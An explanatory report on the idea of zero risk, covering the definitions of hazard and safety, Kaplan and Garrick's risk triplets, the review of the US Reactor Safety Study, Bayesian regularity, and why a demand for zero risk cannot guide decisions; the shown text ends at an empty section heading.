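# Zero risk: safety from every hazard and safety from named causes

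## What risk, hazard and safety mean, and what a claim of zero leaves open

Zero risk is the complete absence of any chance of harm. Governments, companies and engineers claim it, or set it as a goal, for roads, foods, workplaces and machines, and they use the phrase for claims of very different strength. Someone who says "this road carries zero risk" could mean any of these:

- Nobody has died on the road since it opened.
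- Nobody will die on it next year.
- Nobody will die on it in a head-on crash, because a steel barrier separates the two directions.
- Nobody will ever die on it from anything, including a falling tree or a heart attack at the wheel.
- The road is no more dangerous than the law allows.
- A death there is impossible.

A police file can establish whether anyone has died on the road so far, but no file can show whether a tree will ever fall on it.

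An all-hazards zero is the claim or goal that no harm will come from any hazard, known or unknown. A named-cause zero covers only the causes on a stated list, such as head-on crashes.

### Harm, hazard, cause and risk

*Safety aspects* (ISO/IEC, 2014), a guide for people who write safety standards, defines harm as injury or damage to people's health, or damage to property or the environment. It defines a hazard as a potential source of harm. *Society for Risk Analysis Glossary* (Aven, Ben-Haim and colleagues, 2018) gives examples that include fires, toxic materials, pathogens and information, as when a message sets off a panic. A hazard need not hurt anyone, so ice on an empty road is still a hazard.

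A hazard does harm only when someone is exposed to it and an event triggers the harm. From here on, a cause means a hazard together with the event through which it does harm. Ice is a hazard, for example, and a car skidding on it into a cyclist is a cause of death. One hazard can be part of many causes (pedestrians also slip on the same ice and break their hips), so anyone listing causes to reduce to zero needs to distinguish them from hazards.

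"Risk" is a harder word. Sven Ove Hansson (2004), in *Philosophical Perspectives on Risk*, separates five common technical senses and illustrates them with smoking:

- an unwanted event that may or may not happen: lung cancer is a risk for smokers;
- the cause of such an event: smoking is itself a major health risk;
- the probability of such an event: the risk that smoking shortens a smoker's life may be as high as 50%;
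- the statistical expectation value of such events, meaning probability multiplied by a measure of severity, often the number of deaths;
- the fact that someone decides with known probabilities, which decision theorists call a decision "under risk", as opposed to one "under uncertainty".

Professional risk analysts mostly use "risk" to mean the expectation value, which is the probability of a harm multiplied by its severity. On that measure a 1-in-1,000 chance of a crash that kills 50 people equals a 1-in-20 chance of a crash that kills one, since both come to 0.05 expected deaths. In the rest of this report, unless otherwise stated, "risk" means the probability that a stated harm occurs in a stated period. For claims of zero, the choice between probability and expectation value hardly matters, because the expectation value is zero only when the probability is zero (a harm of no severity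 would not be a harm). The decision theorists' sense, in which a decision is made "under risk" only if the probabilities are known, is unsuitable for claims of zero. A traveller who steps onto a rope bridge about which nobody knows anything is not deciding "under risk" in that sense, but may still fall and drown.

### Absolute and relative safety

Niklas Möller, Sven Ove Hansson and Martin Peterson (2006), in *Safety Is More Than the Antonym of Risk*, distinguish two concepts of safety. A thing is safe in the absolute sense only if it poses no risk, and safe in the relative sense if its risk is below some accepted level. They add that the possible harm must be serious enough to make something unsafe, so a lottery ticket isn't unsafe just because it might lose.

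Standards writers have settled on the relative sense of safety. ISO/IEC define it in a guide as "freedom from risk which is not tolerable", and in the guide's first edition they wrote, "There can be no absolute safety." Electropedia's *safety* (2023), an entry on electrical energy storage in an online vocabulary of electrical engineering, repeats the definition almost word for word, with a note that what counts as intolerable needs to be settled case by case.

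The ISO/IEC guide notes that the public often takes "safe" to mean protected from all hazards. It calls this a misunderstanding and defines the word instead as protected from "recognized hazards that are likely to cause harm". This definition leaves out any hazard that nobody has yet recognized, and it aims to make risk tolerable rather than eliminate it. The guide advises avoiding the word "safe" where possible and writing "slip resistant floor-covering" instead of "safe floor-covering", which replaces a vague assurance with a named cause.

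Boholm, Möller and Hansson (2015), in *The Concepts of Risk, Safety, and Security*, found that speakers of everyday English often use "safe" in the comparative, as in "safer", and they take this as evidence against an all-or-nothing meaning. This is weak evidence, because people also say that one glass is emptier than another, even though "empty" has an absolute limit, a glass with nothing in it. A listener who hears that a road is safe could reasonably take it to mean either that the road has no risk or that its risk is low.

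The relative sense of "safe" has its own difficulty, because it lets benefits affect what counts as safe. ISO/IEC list cost effectiveness and suitability for purpose among the factors that determine a tolerable level of risk. But a firefighter can reasonably accept the risk of entering a burning house to rescue a child, and that does not make the house safe. An absolute standard of zero risk at least has the advantage that nobody can negotiate it in exchange for benefits.

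### Safe in fact, safe in someone's opinion

A second distinction is between objective and subjective safety. Safety is objective if it holds whatever anyone believes, and subjective if it consists in someone judging the thing safe. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Risk* (2007) gives the example of a walker who does not know whether the grass snake is poisonous. The species has no poison, so there is no risk of poisoning, however frightened she is.

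Möller (2005), in *Analysing Safety*, argues that a strictly objective concept of safety is out of reach for technology in society. Every evaluation of risk there is an estimate based on incomplete knowledge, so the most anyone can have is an "intersubjective" concept, based on shared evidence and judgement rather than one person's opinion. The argument seems right about what people can establish, but it does not show that there is no fact about whether something is safe. As the snake example shows, a road could be free of some danger even if no one could certify it.

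Incomplete knowledge also bears on how much a low probability is worth. Hansson (2006), in *Safe Design*, imagines a shipbuilder with a convincing plan for an unsinkable ship. A risk analysis puts the probability of sinking incredibly low. An economic analysis then shows that lifeboats would cost more than a billion dollars for each life they could be expected to save, money that would save far more people elsewhere. Should the naval engineer leave the lifeboats out? Hansson thinks not, because the calculations may be wrong, and if they are, the outcome may be disastrous. (The Titanic, which its builders had divided into sixteen watertight compartments, carried lifeboats for about half the people on board.)

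Some invented figures show how much this can matter. Let the analysts put the chance of sinking at one in a billion per voyage. Let there be one chance in 10,000 that their analysis contains a serious mistake, in which case the true chance of sinking is one in 100. The overall probability is then

(0.9999 × 0.000000001) + (0.0001 × 0.01) ≈ 0.000001,

or about one in a million, a thousand times the analysts' figure, and nearly all of it comes from the possibility that they slipped up. In practice nobody has a trustworthy number for the chance of a mistake. As Hansson remarks, it is hard to see how a calculation could correct itself accurately for the possibility that it is wrong.

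Möller, Hansson and Peterson conclude from cases like this that safety depends on both the probabilities and how well people know them. Part of their evidence is that engineers habitually add a further barrier even when they estimate that nobody will need it. In *Safety and decision-making*, Möller (2006) infers from this that making something safer includes reducing uncertainty as well as risk.

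A Bayesian, who attaches a probability to every uncertain statement, can disagree and say that the sum above is the risk, and that the engineer adds lifeboats because a one-in-a-million chance is still above zero. Hansson replies that people lack the mental capacity to assign a probability to everything they are unsure of. Both sides reach the same conclusion about claims of zero, which is that a calculated zero is correct only if the calculation is right.

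### A clean record, a probability of zero, an impossibility

People say "zero" of three quite different states of affairs, and much confusion comes from sliding between them.

The weakest claim of zero risk is that nobody has counted any harm so far. Suppose the chance of a death on a certain road is 5% each year, independently of other years. The chance of ten years without a death is 0.95 to the tenth power, or about 60%, so even a dangerous road like this one is more likely than not to have a decade with no deaths.

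Harm can also occur without being detected. Hansson gives the example of 1,000 people exposed to a chemical that gives 0.5% of them a cancer that otherwise hardly exists. Doctors would notice the five cases at once. If another chemical raised the rate of lung cancer among 1,000 people from 10.0% to 10.5%, it would also make five more people ill. But about 100 cases would be expected anyway, and that number could vary by nine or ten in either direction by chance, so no study of that group could detect the extra five.

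This issue is still debated in radiation protection. In a 1996 position statement that Hansson quotes, the Health Physics Society, an American professional body, advised against estimating risk numerically below certain doses because "zero health effects is the most likely outcome". Hansson calls this untenable, and simple arithmetic supports him. If a group can expect 0.9 extra cases of an illness, and cases arise independently, then zero is the most likely number of extra cases, at about 41%, but the chance of at least one is about 59%.

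A claim that the probability of harm is zero is stronger than a claim that no harm has been recorded, because it also covers the future. Its meaning depends on what the speaker means by probability. Aven and colleagues give the main options as the fraction of times an event would happen if the situation recurred without end, and a person's degree of belief that it will happen. In the second sense, "the probability is zero" expresses complete confidence, which can be mistaken. In Hansson's example, a man opens a revolver, checks it carefully and says he knows that it is empty. Someone then points it at his head and asks permission to pull the trigger. He can sensibly refuse, even though he was sure enough that the gun was empty to put it in a drawer.

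Impossibility is stronger still, because it means that nothing that could happen would produce the harm. (When there are infinitely many possible outcomes, an event can have probability zero and still be possible.) The grass snake cannot poison anyone, because it has no poison. This rules out poisoning but not other harms, since a walker can still jump back from the snake and break an ankle.

### Five blanks

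Hansson thinks designers must first answer the question "Safe against what?" Engineers who design a bridge are normally responsible for making sure it doesn't collapse. But people also fall while climbing its arches, throw things from it onto boats, commit crimes in its dark corners and jump from it to kill themselves, and designers have traditionally not been responsible for preventing most of that. A designer who promised zero risk from the bridge would have to say which of these dangers the promise covered.

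The same goes for any claim of zero. It has five blanks, and the claim has no definite content until someone fills them:

- *H*, the harm;
- *C*, the causes;
- *W*, the people or things under protection;
- *T*, the period;
- *A*, the assumptions.

Let *E* be the event that someone or something in *W* suffers *H* through a cause in *C* during *T*. The claim of zero risk is then

P(*E* | *A*) = 0,

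which reads: given the assumptions, the probability of that event is zero. (Someone who claims impossibility claims more, namely that *E* happens in no possible course of events in which *A* holds.) An all-hazards zero puts everything that could do harm into *C*. A named-cause zero puts a list there.

Suppose a town closes its main street to traffic for a Sunday market, and the mayor says there is zero risk from cars.

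| Blank | The mayor's claim | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| *H*, harm | death | broken wrists, ruined stock |
| *C*, causes | a moving motor vehicle hits someone | bicycles, collapsing stalls, bad oysters |
| *W*, protected | people on foot in the street | people on the streets that take the diverted traffic |
| *T*, period | 8 a.m. to 2 p.m. this Sunday | the other 162 hours of the week |
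| *A*, assumptions | the barriers keep every vehicle out, and nothing parked inside moves | a delivery van that gets through |

With the blanks filled in this way, the mayor is right. If no vehicle moves in the street, no moving vehicle can kill anyone there. But the assumptions carry the whole weight, and a line of algebra shows how much:

P(*E*) = P(*E* | *A*) × P(*A*) + P(*E* | not *A*) × P(not *A*) ≤ P(not *A*).

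The first product is zero, and the second cannot exceed the probability that the assumptions fail. If a van gets past the barriers on one market Sunday in 500, the chance that a vehicle kills someone on a given Sunday is at most 1 in 500, and probably far less, since most vans that stray into a market hit nobody. That is a useful promise, but not a promise of zero. A speaker can also make any claim of zero risk true by assuming enough, for example by saying that nobody will get hurt in a minefield provided nothing goes wrong.

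Risk analysts already fill some of these blanks routinely. One format that Aven and colleagues list describes a risk by its specified consequences, a measure of the uncertainty about them, and the background knowledge behind both, including a judgement of how strong that knowledge is. They also list two common measures for deaths, the expected number in a year and the expected number per 100 million hours of exposure, and the choice between them can reverse a comparison. If a lane has 0.01 expected deaths a year over 20,000 hours of travel, and a highway has one expected death a year over 10 million hours, the highway has a hundred times as many expected deaths a year, but the lane has five times as many per hour of travel.

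Differences over what counts as harm are easy to miss, but they can lead two people who agree on everything a system will do to disagree about whether it is safe. Fearnley and Habli (2025), in *Concept Creep in Safe Artificial Intelligence*, note that safety engineers traditionally counted damage to health, property and the environment, with most attention to direct physical injury, while people who discuss AI safety now also count systemic injustice and milder harms to mental wellbeing.

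The slogans "zero tolerance" and "zero defects" are easy to confuse with zero risk. Zero tolerance means punishing every breach of a rule, however small. Zero defects is a quality programme that American missile makers launched in the 1960s to get workers to make no errors. Unlike a goal such as Vision Zero (Sweden's aim of no deaths or serious injuries on its roads), neither sets the probability of harm at zero. A school can expel every pupil who brings a knife and still have a stabbing, and a factory can make a dangerous product exactly as designed.

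## Zero risk from every possible hazard

Zero risk from every possible hazard can mean that nobody in the protected group suffers the harm in any future that is possible given the assumptions. It can also have the weaker meaning that such harm has probability zero.

Critics object that zero risk from every possible hazard is contradictory, unattainable, unverifiable, and useless for choosing between options. The remark "there is no such thing as zero risk" can mean any of these objections, and some can be right while others are wrong. For instance, the last wolf in a country may be dead even if nobody can be sure of it, so a state of affairs can be attainable without being verifiable. The next section discusses the last objection, which concerns choice rather than truth.

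### Is it contradictory?

A contradictory sentence is false in all circumstances, so a single circumstance in which all-hazards zero is true is enough to clear it. Here is one: nobody aboard an uncrewed space probe will die on the way to Jupiter, in any possible future. The probe may explode, but there is nobody on it to kill. (If "harm" includes damage to property, as it does for ISO/IEC, the claim is false again.)

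This may seem to evade the question, since people who promise safety promise it to somebody. The case for a contradiction is stronger where there are people to protect. Hazards can by definition do harm, so it is contradictory to say that people are exposed to hazards and that no harm to them is possible. This shows only that the strong form requires a world without hazards, or one in which nobody can be exposed to them.

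Kaplan and Garrick (1981), in *On The Quantitative Definition of Risk*, a paper risk analysts still use, give another argument that risk cannot be zero. They express risk symbolically as hazard divided by safeguards. The ocean is a hazard, and crossing it in a rowboat is very risky, while crossing it in the liner Queen Elizabeth is not. Adding safeguards can make the fraction as small as we like but never zero, so they conclude that "Risk is never zero, but it can be small." But the fraction is zero if the hazard is zero. Someone who stays on land has no risk of drowning in mid-Atlantic. Engineers call removing a hazard "inherent safety", and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of replacing flammable materials with ones that do not burn. The equation therefore shows that safeguards alone cannot reduce risk to zero, but not that zero risk is contradictory.

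The claim contradicts itself if it promises a mortal that he will never die from any cause, because a mortal dies in every possible future if the period is long enough. *Staying Regular?*, a lecture by the philosopher Alan Hájek, opens with former US Surgeon General C. Everett Koop telling the comic character Ali G that his chance of eventually dying was 100%. Shortening the period to an afternoon removes the contradiction, because it is logically possible for a mortal to survive an afternoon. Removing old age from the list of causes also removes the contradiction, but it starts to turn the claim into a named-cause zero.

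### Can anyone attain it?

For living people over an ordinary period, the obstacle to zero risk is factual. Suppose a factory has three safety valves, each with a 1-in-1,000 chance of failing when needed. If they fail independently, the chance that all three fail is one in a billion. A fourth valve makes it one in a trillion, and no number of valves makes it zero. Even these figures are too low, because one fire or maintenance mistake can disable all the valves together, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out. If the chance of such a fire is 1 in 100,000, the chance of total failure is at least 1 in 100,000, even with fifty valves.

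Small risks also add up over time. Someone who never ages but has a 1 in 2,000 chance of dying each year has a 50% chance of dying within about 1,400 years and a 99% chance of dying within about 9,200. If the yearly risk instead halved every year, her total chance of ever dying would stay below 1 in 1,000, but it still wouldn't be zero.

Removing every hazard, rather than guarding against it, appears impossible. Some hazards are other people. If other cars box in a careful driver, the driver may have no way to avoid a crash. Other hazards are inside the body, such as an artery that can burst even in a padded room, so removing every hazard would mean removing the person. This argument rests on what is known about bodies and their surroundings. It is about as strong as such arguments get, but it does not prove that no arrangement of matter could keep someone alive through the next hour in all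 possible futures.

### The list of hazards

Verifying that the risk from every possible hazard is zero would take a complete list of what can go wrong and a reason to think that none of it will. Kaplan and Garrick describe a case in Los Angeles in which some people put a rattlesnake in a man's mailbox. If anyone had asked him whether reaching into the mailbox was a risk, he would have said "Of course not." Even a careful list of a mailbox's dangers, such as a sharp edge or a wasp, could have left out the snake.

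They define risk in a way that makes this problem visible. A risk analysis, they say, answers three questions: what can happen, how likely it is, and what the consequences would be. Each answer is a triplet of a scenario *s*, its probability *p* and its damage *x*, and the risk is the whole set:

R = {(*s*ᵢ, *p*ᵢ, *x*ᵢ)}, for *i* = 1, 2, ..., *N*.

With invented figures, the risk of a village ferry might look like this:

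| Scenario | Probability in a year | Deaths |
|---|---|---|
| Hits a rock in fog | 1 in 500 | 2 |
| Engine fire | 1 in 2,000 | 5 |
| Capsizes when overloaded | 1 in 10,000 | 40 |
| Anything else | ? | ? |

Kaplan and Garrick keep the whole table rather than reducing it to expected deaths, which are 0.004 for both the rock and the capsizing. In the table, the weaker form of an all-hazards zero means that every scenario with any damage has probability zero, including those in the bottom row. In *The Words of Risk Analysis*, Kaplan (1997) recalls that he and Garrick put a small "c", for "complete", after the closing bracket to stress that the set should contain every possible scenario.

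Critics had told nuclear engineers that no analysis can cover every scenario, because the true list is infinite and any analysis is finite. They worried about what the analysts had not thought of. Kaplan and Garrick accept the point but deny that it counts against building reactors, because an analysis of any alternative would have the same gap. This is a fair reply for choosing between two options, although the gap need not be the same size for both. A new kind of reactor probably has more unforeseen hazards than a windmill. The reply does not help someone who claims that a single option has zero risk, because any gap in the analysis leaves that claim unproved.

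Their remedy is the bottom row. They add a category, *s* with the number *N* + 1, which contains by definition every scenario that the analysts have not listed. This makes the list logically complete, and it turns "what about the things you have not thought of?" into a question about the probability of one more row. To answer it they use Bayes' theorem, the rule for revising probabilities in the light of evidence. The evidence is that no unlisted scenario has yet occurred. If such accidents happen at random with frequency *f* per year, the chance of seeing none in *T* years is e^(−*fT*), so

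new weight on *f* ∝ old weight on *f* × e^(−*fT*).

High frequencies become less probable as quiet years pass. Suppose an analyst's initial belief about *f* follows an exponential distribution with an average of 1 in 100 per year. After 900 quiet years of operation, summed over many plants, the average falls to 1 in 1,000, and after 9,900 years to 1 in 10,000, but it never reaches zero. The result depends heavily on the initial belief. For an analyst who started at 1 in 10,000, the same 900 years would barely change the average, lowering it to 1 in 10,900.

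The clean record of the "other" category is no evidence of how often unlisted accidents happen. Kaplan and Garrick treat it as good evidence, but they also note that the record is always clean, because analysts would have moved any scenario that had occurred onto the list. The record would therefore be clean whatever the true frequency. Suppose engineers write a new list every ten years, and each decade brings one accident of a kind missing from the current list. After each accident they add that kind to the list, and the "other" category again shows no accidents. A better test would count how often past accidents were missing from the lists in use at the time, which in this example is once per decade.

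### The Lewis review

The argument about completeness started with the Reactor Safety Study, also known as WASH-1400, which the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission published in 1975. The study estimated the probability and consequences of accidents at American nuclear power plants. Its analysts drew event trees, which start from a mishap such as a burst pipe and branch wherever a safeguard may work or fail. They also drew fault trees, which work back from a failure to the combinations of faults that could produce it. They studied two reactors in detail and extended the results to 98 more.

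A group under the physicist Harold Lewis then reviewed the study for the commission. In *Risk Assessment Review Group Report to the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission*, Lewis, Budnitz and colleagues (1978) found the method sound, but could not tell whether the estimated probability of a core melt was too high or too low. They were certain that the study understated the uncertainty. They wrote that it is "conceptually impossible to be complete in a mathematical sense" when constructing such trees. They thought the important thing was to show with reasonable assurance that the omissions are small, and they counted an omission as significant if it would at least double the overall risk.

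The group could not agree on whether the study had met that standard. Nobody had found a new accident sequence that doubled or tripled the estimate. If the analysts had missed an important sequence, several hundred reactor-years of operation might have shown early signs of it, and the only candidate was a 1975 fire at the Browns Ferry plant in Alabama. Some members concluded that unidentified sequences would multiply the risk by a small factor at most, not by ten. Others had "a nagging uncertainty that something will turn up". One member, the physicist Frank von Hippel, questioned whether the method could ever give that much confidence about such a complex machine.

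Six months later, in March 1979, a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted. The water supply to its steam generators failed, a relief valve stuck open, and the operators cut back the emergency cooling because they misread what was happening. The accident happened even though the Reactor Safety Study had already ranked small leaks, disturbances of this general kind and human error as important contributors to the risk. Lewis and colleagues had complained that the commission's priorities did not reflect this finding.

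A risk estimate can reasonably leave out small contributions. If analysts put a risk at 1 in 10,000 and overlook a sequence of events with a probability of one in a million, their figure is off by 1%. But a claim of zero risk is false if they overlook even one sequence with any probability at all. Incompleteness remained a problem as quantitative risk analysis matured. Looking back on the field, Garrick named it as the criticism that stands out above all others.

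### Giving a probability to what nobody has thought of

Philosophers of science have the same problem with theories. Abner Shimony introduced the "catch-all" hypothesis in 1970. Ruhmkorff's *Unconceived alternatives and the cathedral problem* describes it as the hypothesis that all the available theories are false. It matters whenever someone reasons by elimination. A detective who has cleared every other known suspect can conclude that the gardener is guilty only if nobody else could have done it.

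Bayes' theorem requires the probability of the evidence under each hypothesis. An engineer can often estimate this for a listed hypothesis. For example, a damp patch on the wall is likely if a pipe is leaking. But there is no obvious way to say how likely a damp patch is under the catch-all hypothesis, that the fault is something nobody has ever imagined, because that hypothesis does not describe any specific fault. According to *On the Truth-Convergence of Open-Minded Bayesianism*, Shimony responded by making inference relative to the hypotheses that people have seriously proposed, and enlarging that set as they propose more.

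When the set grows, an analyst must also decide how to revise her probabilities. Suppose she gives the catch-all 1%, then hears of a new way for a dam to fail and judges it worth 0.4%. She could take the 0.4% out of the catch-all, leaving 0.6%, or she could decide that she had been short of imagination and raise the catch-all to 2%. Steele and Stefánsson, in *Belief Revision for Growing Awareness*, ask whether the usual Bayesian maxim of holding fixed whatever new information does not directly affect can be extended to such cases. Many philosophers think that orthodox Bayesianism cannot handle them, because it would have to rely on catch-alls. De Canson, in *The Nature of Awareness Growth*, argues that it handles them particularly well, on what she calls the refinement view. If de Canson is right, the analyst need not abandon orthodox probability theory when her list grows. But she can keep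 her probabilities consistent without knowing whether to give the catch-all 1% or 10%, and zero risk from every possible hazard requires that the catch-all contain nothing harmful at all.

### Probability zero

Suppose, though, that someone did arrive at a probability of zero for all harm. Would that settle the matter?

Suppose a dart with an infinitely fine tip is equally likely to land anywhere along the width of a board one metre wide. The chance that it lands in a given stretch equals the length of that stretch in metres, so it is 0.5 for the left half and 0.01 for a particular centimetre. A single point has no length, so its probability is zero. The probability can't be higher, because if every point had even a one-in-a-million chance, a million and one points would have a combined chance above 1. The dart still lands on some point, so an event of probability zero happens with every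 throw.

If the board is connected to a bomb that goes off only when the dart hits the exact midpoint, the probability of an explosion is zero, but an explosion is still possible. As far as the dart is concerned, this machine meets the weaker form of all-hazards zero but not the strong form. In Hájek's version with money, one option pays a million dollars if the dart lands on the midpoint, and the other pays nothing. Both have an expected value of zero, but he thinks the first is plainly better because it can only help. By the same reasoning, a board without a bomb is better than a board with one, even though the probabilities of harm are equal.

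Many Bayesians want to close this gap by forbidding such zeros. Under their principle, "regularity", a rational person gives probability zero only to what is impossible. Statisticians call this advice Cromwell's rule when it applies to contingent statements, which could be true or false. Dennis Lindley named the rule after Oliver Cromwell, who in 1650 begged the Church of Scotland to think it possible that they might be mistaken. The practical reason for the rule is that evidence can't raise a probability of zero, because Bayes' theorem multiplies the old probability by a factor that depends on the evidence, and zero times anything is zero. An inspector who gives probability zero to rust inside a cable will still give it probability zero after seeing brown water drip out. If regularity is correct, nobody can rationally give probability zero to a death on a road next year, because such a death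 is contingent.

Yudkowsky (2008), in *0 And 1 Are Not Probabilities*, goes further and proposes dropping zero and one from the probability scale. He converts a probability *p* into odds, *p*/(1 − *p*), and takes ten times the base-10 logarithm to get decibels. On this scale, each piece of evidence adds or subtracts decibels. If the inspector puts the chance of a rusted cable at 1 in 10,000, she is at about −40 decibels. A test result that is 100 times more likely for a sound cable than for a rusted one lowers that by 20 to −60, or about one in a million. A second, independent test with the same result takes her to −80. Probability zero is at minus infinity, so no finite number of such results can get her there.

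The change of scale does not prove this by itself, since a different scale would include zero. The argument depends on the premise that every piece of evidence has finite strength, because any observer may have misread the dial. That is very plausible for cables but less so for logic, where "the cable is rusted and not rusted" seems to deserve a probability of zero, and the ordinary rules of probability require it. Yudkowsky accepts that mathematicians would have to rederive some theorems. He also remarks that a die might land on its edge or be hit by a meteor, and that one could restore certainty with a "magical symbol" for all the possibilities he has not considered. He would rather do without this symbol, which would serve the same purpose as Kaplan and Garrick's bottom row.

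Regularity is the principle that anything possible must have a probability above zero. Hájek thinks every interesting version of it is false. If "possible" means logically possible, a person must give some probability to Clinton being the number 17, because that breaks no rule of logic. If it means metaphysically possible, a thinker must give some probability to there being no thinking things, although her own thinking refutes it. The most plausible version covers only what is a live possibility for the person concerned. But a dart could land on any point of a dartboard, so every point is a live possibility, and ordinary probability theory has to give almost all of them zero.

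Defenders of regularity, among them the philosopher David Lewis, answer that the points should have infinitesimal probabilities, greater than zero but smaller than every ordinary positive number. That works for this board. Hájek replies with boards that have more points, and calls the result an arms race. In *Cardinality and Bayesian regularity*, Pruss (2012) supports Hájek's side by proving that once the possibilities sufficiently outnumber the available probability values, some possibility must get zero. Hofweber (2018) objects that this argument rests on a mistake about the role numbers play in measuring probability, and that a regular measure exists for a space of possibilities of any size. Hájek answers that choosing the numbers to suit each case departs a long way from standard probability theory, which fixes them in advance.

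The dispute is still open, but it makes little difference to assessing the risks of roads or reactors. Real darts have blunt tips, so they don't hit single points, and Pruss (2021), in *A Classical Way Forward for the Regularity and Normalization Problems*, notes that the most discussed cases, such as continuous spinners, do not come up in scientific practice, though some others do. Neither position supports a claim of zero risk from every possible hazard. If regularity holds, it is irrational to give probability zero to a harm that could happen. If it fails, doing so is sometimes rational, but the harm could still happen.

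Waiting would not settle the claim either, because a year without deaths is only one of the possible futures it covers. The sentence "no harm occurs in any possible future" has a clear meaning, and it is occasionally true, as with the empty space probe. But where there are people to protect, nobody can list everything it covers or confirm that it holds.

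## Why a demand for zero risk from everything cannot guide a choice

Nobody can show that an option carries no risk from any hazard. A cautious person might still try to use the demand for zero as a rule for deciding, and accept an option only if no harm at all can come of it. The case against such a rule has five steps:

1. The rule permits an option only if it carries no risk of harm from any hazard.
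2. Every available option, including doing nothing, carries some risk of harm.
3. So the rule permits none of the available options.
4. A rule that forbids every option equally gives no reason to choose one over another.
5. So the rule cannot guide the choice.

Step 1 only states the rule. Step 2 is a factual claim, and it is true for living people over any ordinary period, because a heart can stop or a ceiling can fall whatever anyone decides. Step 4 holds because the rule only passes or fails each option and does not rank options that get the same result.

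In this example with invented figures, a town of 100,000 people takes its water from a river. The council can leave the water untreated, chlorinate it or shut off the supply.

| Option | Deaths a year from infection | From chlorine and its by-products | From lack of piped water | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leave untreated | 30 | 0 | 0 | 30 |
| Chlorinate | 1 | 2 | 0 | 3 |
| Shut off | 8 | 0 | 60 | 68 |

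(If the council shuts off the supply, people die because the hydrants are dry when houses catch fire and because hospitals cannot wash anything. Others catch infections from ponds and rain barrels.)

None of the three options meets the zero rule, but choosing the least total risk leads to chlorination. Strictly, total risk also includes every other cause of death. If 900 residents die of other causes each year whatever the council does, the totals become 930, 903 and 968, and the order stays the same.

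Even if the council had a free filter that prevented every death in the table, 900 residents would still die each year of other causes, such as heart disease and falls. The filter would therefore fail a rule that demands zero risk from every hazard. A councillor who demands "zero risk" but would be happy with the filter must mean zero deaths from water, which is zero risk from a named cause.

The zero rule permits an option only if its total risk is zero, while the least-total-risk rule picks whichever option has the lowest total risk. Risk is never negative, so any option with zero risk also has the lowest risk. The two rules therefore agree whenever the zero rule permits anything. When every option carries some risk, the zero rule permits nothing, but the least-total-risk rule still picks an option.

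The zero rule gives the same results as a calculation in which a death is infinitely bad. Infinity multiplied by 3 in 100,000 or by 68 in 100,000 is still infinity, so chlorinating the water and cutting it off come out equally bad. Someone could accept this and conclude that the council does wrong whatever it does. That may be a coherent view of morality, but it doesn't help the council decide how to vote.

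### Precaution in every direction

The best-known version of the argument concerns the precautionary principle, the idea that people should act against a suspected danger before they have proof of it. Sunstein (2003), in *Beyond the Precautionary Principle*, collects versions of the principle that differ greatly in strength. Under the Rio Declaration, which a United Nations conference adopted in 1992, a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures against serious or irreversible damage. Sunstein thinks that weak versions like this are truisms, though useful when somebody demands proof of harm before acting. He argues against a strong version, which requires regulation whenever there is a possible risk to health, safety or the environment, even if the evidence is speculative and the cost high.

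He objects that the strong version leads "in no direction at all", because regulation has risks of its own. It can deprive people of something that would have saved them. Strict testing keeps dangerous drugs off the market, but it also keeps useful ones from patients who need them. Regulation can also push people towards a dangerous substitute. A ban on nuclear power may mean burning more coal, and some replacements for asbestos cause cancer.

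One of Sunstein's cases resembles the invented town. In 2001 the US government was deciding whether to lower the limit for arsenic in drinking water from 50 parts per billion to 10. The change would cost over $200 million a year, and estimates of the lives it would save ran from five a year to over 100. But the lower limit could also put people at risk. The head of the Environmental Protection Agency said that the cost of removing arsenic had forced some water companies to close in places where it occurs naturally at 700 parts per billion or more, and that their customers then dug wells and drank worse water. A regulator who had to avoid every possible risk could therefore neither lower the limit nor leave it alone.

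Sunstein argues that many people find strong precaution helpful because they see only some of the risks. People mind losses more than missed gains, notice dangers that come easily to mind, and tend to believe that nature is benign. Someone in the town who fears chlorine because it is a chemical, and forgets about typhoid because it is natural, will think that precaution clearly means leaving the water untreated, even though that choice would result in 30 deaths a year.

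The strong principle that Sunstein criticises counts only risks with some minimal scientific plausibility. A demand for zero risk from every hazard lacks that filter, so it forbids everything the strong principle forbids and more, and is at least as paralysing. It is also easier to argue against, because a critic only has to show some possibility of harm on each side of a choice. Sunstein has to show case by case that the dangers on both sides are plausible, and he is more convincing about drugs than about ground-level ozone, which he suggests may protect people from skin cancer.

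### Anything can lead to a war

In *Great Uncertainty About Small Things*, a paper on the debate over nanotechnology, Hansson (2005) studies what he calls mere possibility arguments, which have the form "*A* can lead to *B*; *B* should not happen; so nobody should do *A*." Enthusiasts use a positive version, in which *B* is something wonderful and so everyone should do *A*. Hansson points out that people can construct an unlimited number of these arguments. For example, almost any action or failure to act can start a quarrel that ends in a war.

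Some of these arguments are good. A visitor to an arms factory picks up a newly made pistol and puts it to his head for fun, and someone warns him that it might be loaded. He should listen, even though nobody has any reason to believe that it is loaded, because he gives up only a joke. Someone might similarly argue that scientists should not develop tiny devices to carry drugs to a diseased organ, because the devices might prove toxic after years of use. But the devices might also cure people better than any existing treatment, so heeding this warning could lead to deaths.

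Hansson proposes two tests for telling such cases apart. The test of alternative effects is to look for an opposite result that is at least as plausible and important. Brain implants might let someone control another person's behaviour, but they might also let a disabled person regain control of her limbs. The test of alternative causes is to check whether the bad result is just as plausible without the action. Some critics fear that nanotechnology will widen the gap between those who have it and those who do not, but any useful technology might do that, including whichever one was funded instead. When there is an equally strong argument on the other side, the original argument loses its force, but the opposite conclusion does not follow.

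Both tests involve weighing one possibility against another. An all-hazards rule does not allow this, because each option is judged alone and rejected if it could cause any harm. Under this rule, the visitor to the arms factory may not pull the trigger, but he also may not put the pistol down, because it might go off.

Hansson (2011), in *Coping with the unpredictable effects of future technologies*, makes the two tests part of a longer procedure. People first collect possibilities that support different choices, and scientists refute those they can or make them more precise. People then apply the two tests and weigh the remaining possibilities by how novel the danger is, whether it is limited in space and time, and whether it interferes with complex systems. Finally, they look for a course of action that they could defend in hindsight. A possibility that remains after all these steps could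 justify drastic precautions, but the reason would be that it is more serious than the competing possibilities.

### A right not to be put at risk

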